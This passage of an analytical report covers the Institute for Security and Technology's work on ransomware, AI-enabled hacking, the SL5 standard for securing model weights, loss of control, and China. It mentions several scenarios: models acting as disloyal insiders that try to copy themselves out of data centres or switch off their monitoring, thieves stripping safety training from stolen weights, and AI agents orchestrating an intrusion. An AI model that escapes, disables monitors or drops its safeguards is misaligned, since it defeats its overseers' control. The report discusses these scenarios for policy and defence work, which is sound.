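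These figures support a narrow version of the claim. Encryption shuts down hospitals and pipelines, so a shift towards stealing data makes a national emergency less likely. But Mandiant's percentages are shares of its own caseload, so the number of encryption cases still rose if that caseload grew by more than about 26% in the year.

The financial data are less encouraging. Ransomware losses reported to the FBI fell from almost $60 million in 2023 to $32 million in 2025, but victims also reported $122 million in losses from data extortion in 2025. Many victims never report to the FBI. Firms that trace cryptocurrency estimate that ransom payments worldwide fell only slightly, from just over $1 billion in 2023 to just under $1 billion in 2025. Two attacks in Britain in 2025 cost its economy billions. Kaiser (2026), a former FBI cyber official now at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, testified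 at the same hearing as Stifel and still ranked these crimes among the top national security concerns. Halcyon has a commercial reason to emphasize the threat, and IST has a reason to report success.

The task force's effect on crime is much harder to see than its effect on policy. Payments reached a record in 2023, when IST already counted significant progress on half its recommendations, so it is hard to credit the task force with much of the improvement. Stifel gave several other causes, including better backups, tools that catch intruders early, and police operations that broke up leading gangs. Criminals also have less leverage when they steal data than when they lock a hospital's computers. The task force had called for a sustained campaign against the gangs, so it may deserve part of the credit for the police work, but the police had their own reasons to act after Colonial Pipeline.

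### AI and the defender's advantage

In his February 2025 talk, Reiner gave IST's assessment of how AI was changing hacking. He said the advantage was "trending toward the defender", except in phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) and deepfakes. He considered this unusual, since defenders are normally behind. They have to guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one. He expected this favorable period for defenders to end "relatively quickly".

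He said AI was already helping attackers choose targets and find weaknesses faster, and that software agents might in future carry out a whole operation by themselves. Nine months later, the AI company Anthropic published what Stifel called the first evidence of AI agents orchestrating most of an intrusion. Anthropic had detected and stopped the operation.

In her April 2026 testimony, Stifel warned that far more people could take up cybercrime if AI agents that can plan and carry out intrusions became widespread. AI companies were also saying that their best models could find and exploit unknown software flaws much faster than before. If they were right, she said, defenders could no longer rely on flaws being hard to find, or on having time to install a newly announced patch before large-scale attacks on unpatched systems began.

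Her warnings agree with Reiner's forecast, but she was mostly describing what might happen, so they do not show that the window has closed. "Relatively quickly" is also too vague to test. The fall in encryption during 2025 suggests that organisations with good backups and early detection could still defend themselves that year.

Automation could help attackers even if it gave them no new techniques, because cheap AI lets them make more attempts. If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, a hundred attempts have about a 10% chance of getting in at least once, and a thousand have about 63%. Good security practice lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds.

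Ordinary precautions can greatly lower those odds. At Reiner's 2021 hearing, Walden cited a Microsoft estimate that more than 99% of cyberattacks would fail if everyone used multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. But Reiner told the same hearing that many organisations lacked the knowledge or money to prepare. Those organisations may never have had a chance to protect themselves.

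Stifel thought defensive uses of AI might eventually prevail over attacks, provided the tools reached organisations that had never had good security. In August 2026 IST started a project for such organisations, the operators of essential services that it calls "cyber-poor". According to IST's *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint to Confront AI Cyber Disruption*, Joshua Corman developed the project, and Jen Ellis, one of Reiner's co-chairs from 2021, leads it with David Batz.

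## The security and control of frontier AI

At the July 2025 exercise in the Rocky Mountains, AI company leaders and former officials each expected the other side to know how to use the AI tools. Reiner wrote in his letter for the Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 annual report that the exercise had strengthened his conviction that technology had "outrun the playbooks we've long relied on" and that IST should help write new ones. He also passed on a former defence official's remark that ordinary military wargames cannot produce such insights because private companies rarely take part.

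No other participant appears to have published an account. Reiner admitted that IST's staff had meant to cause some confusion, though of a different kind. He did not describe the scenario. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the trouble came from the participants and how much from the game's design.

### Why stolen model weights matter

IST's most concrete response to the speed of AI development is the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 and works on protecting frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. In *Security*, a talk she gave as the task force's co-leader, Thiergart (2025) explained that a thief could remove the safety training and then use the model for anything. She was also worried about the theft of research secrets, sabotage, and the models themselves, which might act like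 disloyal employees and try to copy themselves out of the data centre.

Thiergart said that sabotage would matter more if Chinese companies could soon build equally good models, even though theft might then seem to matter less. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, she expects progress to speed up so sharply that a company set back by weeks or months might never catch up. Her argument depends on that forecast, and she said that nobody knows how long a recovery would take.

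The name SL5 comes from a scale of five security levels that the American research organisation RAND (2024) defined for protecting model weights. A company at Level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at Level 3 can keep out criminal gangs. Level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could reach it with existing tools.

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3. On 5 December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at Level 3 or just below. Both estimates are informal, but they suggest slow progress.

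### What the draft standard would require

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Thiergart and Reiner co-led the project. The group grew from about 40 people in May 2025 to more than 100 by the end of the year, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its main product is a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026. Reiner is the last of its six listed authors.

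The draft contains 43 controls, or security requirements, in 10 families. It adds to a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use, so a company can see what Level 5 would require beyond the rules it already follows. The imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, because the task force wants companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

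One control, for example, is meant to prevent exfiltration (the removal of data without permission). The company would keep its most valuable weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network with no internet connection. Hardware at the boundary would limit how much data could leave each second, even if hackers had taken over every computer inside.

If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a data centre connection of ten gigabits a second. To make the theft take a year, the company would have to limit the outward flow to about half a megabit a second, or roughly 10,000 words of plain text a second. That is plenty for a few hundred researchers reading the model's answers. But 100,000 AI agents writing 50 words a second each would need 500 times as much, and the draft's main use case is a company close to automating its AI research. Thiergart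 and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave, or sending out only brief experiment plans for weaker models to carry out.

A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would get them past the limit in three months instead of a year. The limit also does almost nothing to protect research secrets, which Thiergart said can be just a few lines of code and would take a fraction of a second to send out. Those need other controls, including a rule that two people must approve sensitive operations.

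Each enclave must also be in a single facility, and staff would have to carry any larger transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives. Companies that train one model across several sites might find this unworkable. The draft acknowledges this problem and invites ideas. Its only example, which it calls "speculative", is for sites to exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

### Cost, feasibility and the project's departure from IST

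The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help, and says that nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated enemy has poisoned. It also reports that current Nvidia chips lack some of the desired protections. Thiergart raised practical objections in her talk: AI companies employ many foreign engineers, government clearances take too long, and the strict separation of information normal in secret programmes would slow research too much.

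*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research and massive investment. Five years from the task force's start would be 2030, a year or two after its target. The post also argues that companies have poor incentives to pay for this security. A company that spends heavily on it may fall behind its competitors, while other people would bear much of the harm from a stolen model.

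The task force proposes "optionality", meaning that companies would prepare early so they could move to Level 5 within six months of deciding to. This is a sensible way to bring together engineers from rival companies, but it leaves the decision with the companies, and keeping the option open is expensive because the buildings and chips must be in place first. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the security of these companies is a national security responsibility and should not be a private business decision. A separate RAND study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that their oversight bodies had set common security rules because they thought market forces were too weak.

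The critics have the better argument on incentives. The task force's technical work would still be useful under their approach, since a government can't enforce a standard that nobody has written. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level. Illinois has already taken a smaller step towards making security compulsory. Its new law will require large developers, from January 2027, to protect their model weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

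The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) shows that the standard was still at version 0.1 when the task force updated its website in June 2026. By then the project seems to have been leaving IST, or to have left already. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes Thiergart as a former IST senior director who founded and runs a separate organisation called Security Level 5. That organisation is building mock data centres with AI companies and plans another version of the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026) does not include SL5 in its list of current projects. IST says it "incubated" the task force, so it may have planned the departure. Reiner can fairly claim some credit for starting the work, but his role in its next stage is unclear.

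### Loss of control and AI that improves itself

IST's interest in AI is older than the task force. The institute's own account, *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI*, traces it to a 2017 roundtable with leading developers, followed in 2018 by a joint study with a centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In December 2023 Zoe Brammer wrote a report for IST on how access to a model affects its risks. It used a grid to compare types of risk across degrees of access, because someone who can download a model can do things with it that someone typing questions into a website can't. Louie Kangeter's June 2024 report examined the stages of a model's life and where developers and others could act to prevent malicious use. Reiner did not write either report.

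In 2025 IST turned its attention to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. More than 30 people from AI companies, government and research institutes joined its working groups, and IST ran two crisis simulations whose scenarios included loss of control. It is now building a framework of "indications and warnings", a method from the intelligence services in which analysts list the signs that would come before an attack, such as troops leaving their barracks, and then watch for them. For AI, a sign might be a model that tries to switch off the software monitoring it. The analogy is limited because intelligence services can learn the signs from many past wars, while nobody has a comparable record for AI.

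The SL5 draft does less to prevent loss of control than IST's publicity implies. Reiner writes in his letter that the task force aims to keep states from stealing or manipulating AI systems "while preventing loss of control". Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and isolating a network would hinder both spies and a model trying to escape. But they say this version has no measures specific to misaligned AI. Thiergart also thinks containment could only delay an AI far more capable than people.

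In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began a project on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026) says this will probably happen through many small improvements that compound, and that nobody has agreed which signs should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause in development. Krystal Jackson, who came from the University of California, Berkeley, leads the project, which started with an $875,000 grant. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, is IST's partner and supports the project.

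Another project looks for gaps in how companies comply with US export controls on AI chips and how officials enforce them. IST and the Future of Life Institute also surveyed national security practitioners on what AI means for their work. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes a meeting of experts to discuss the results.

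Reiner has had a small public role in this work. As head of IST, he commented on the self-improvement project when it started, welcoming Jackson and promising "pragmatic solutions for both industry and government". He does not appear to have said in 2026 whether governments should slow AI development or what laws they should pass. IST's announcement describes a pause as one possible response but does not recommend one, and Reiner's comment does not mention a pause.

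### Reiner on China

In July 2025 Reiner told The Economist that there was still "a huge gap in our understanding" of how far China had gone in using DeepSeek for military and intelligence purposes. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. He added that China probably lacked similar guardrails on its models, so it might get "more powerful insights, faster".

Evidence published that October partly filled the gap. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of Chinese military procurement documents from the previous six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They noted that this was a small number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Researchers at Xian Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds (Taipei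 Times, 2025), but the speed doesn't show whether the assessments were any good. Reiner was right that outsiders knew little, and the documents are better evidence that China's military wants these tools than of how it uses them.

His point about guardrails is weaker. Guardrails mainly make a model refuse certain requests, so a model without them will answer more questions, but not necessarily answer them better. Any military with a copy of the weights could also train the refusals away, as Thiergart warned that thieves would. Reiner did hedge with "probably" and "possibly".

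His other remarks on China combine competition with support for dialogue. In 2022 he cited China's possible adoption of AI in nuclear command as a reason for the United States to explore it too, but he was also promoting a hotline that would include Beijing. IST likewise tries to make American chip controls harder to evade, while IST says its strategic stability centre is building links with Chinese counterparts on the risks of frontier AI. Rivals can compete and talk at the same time, as the superpowers did in the Cold War, but Chinese participants may be warier of an organisation that also helps to keep chips from their country.

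Reiner is gloomier about diplomacy in his letter than in his earlier interviews. He wrote that the rules-based international order had "collapsed" in 2025. After visiting the United Nations that April, he also wrote that he and Thomas Pickering, a veteran American ambassador, agreed that dialogue had never been harder or more important.

### Donors and independence

IST's 2025 donors include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the German and Swiss foreign ministries and a Canadian government programme. Foundations concerned with AI risk also donated, including Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Some donors chose to remain anonymous.

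An organisation may avoid conclusions that would upset its funders, or choose projects because money is available for them. Coefficient Giving paid for the SL5 Task Force. Microsoft and Amazon run data centres that might have to meet an SL5 standard at considerable expense, or they could sell services that meet it. Eric Grosse, who proposed CATALINK, also contributed to the SL5 draft, and a donor fund in his and Brenda Baker's names supports IST.

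IST replies that it brings together technical experts, business leaders and policymakers and balances their views, which allows it to "maintain independence and avoid government or industry biases". The variety of its donors partly supports this, since Meta and the Future of Life Institute are unlikely to want the same AI policy. But the donor list gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any one donor dominates. The grant for the self-improvement project alone equals about 9% of IST's 2025 revenue.

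The SL5 draft is mildly encouraging on this point, because its demands on data centres are severe and a group trying to please Microsoft and Amazon would probably have written something easier. The standard is voluntary, which suits the companies, but IST had good reason to make it so whoever was paying, since it needed their engineers' help and cannot compel anyone. Money is more likely to affect which subjects IST takes up. Reiner and the foundations that fund IST's AI work were already worried about catastrophic risk, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

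IST also says its work has influenced other organizations. According to its annual report, Anthropic launched a tracker on its Transparency Hub, a website about its models and safety practices, "inspired by IST's work", and South Korea's AI safety institute is using IST's frameworks to develop a map of AI risks. The report quotes neither institution, so both claims rest on IST's word. The claim about Anthropic is plausible, since several of the company's security staff contributed to the SL5 draft, but that was a different project. The evidence IST offers for the influence of its AI work is weaker than the outside evidence that its ransomware task force influenced the White House.
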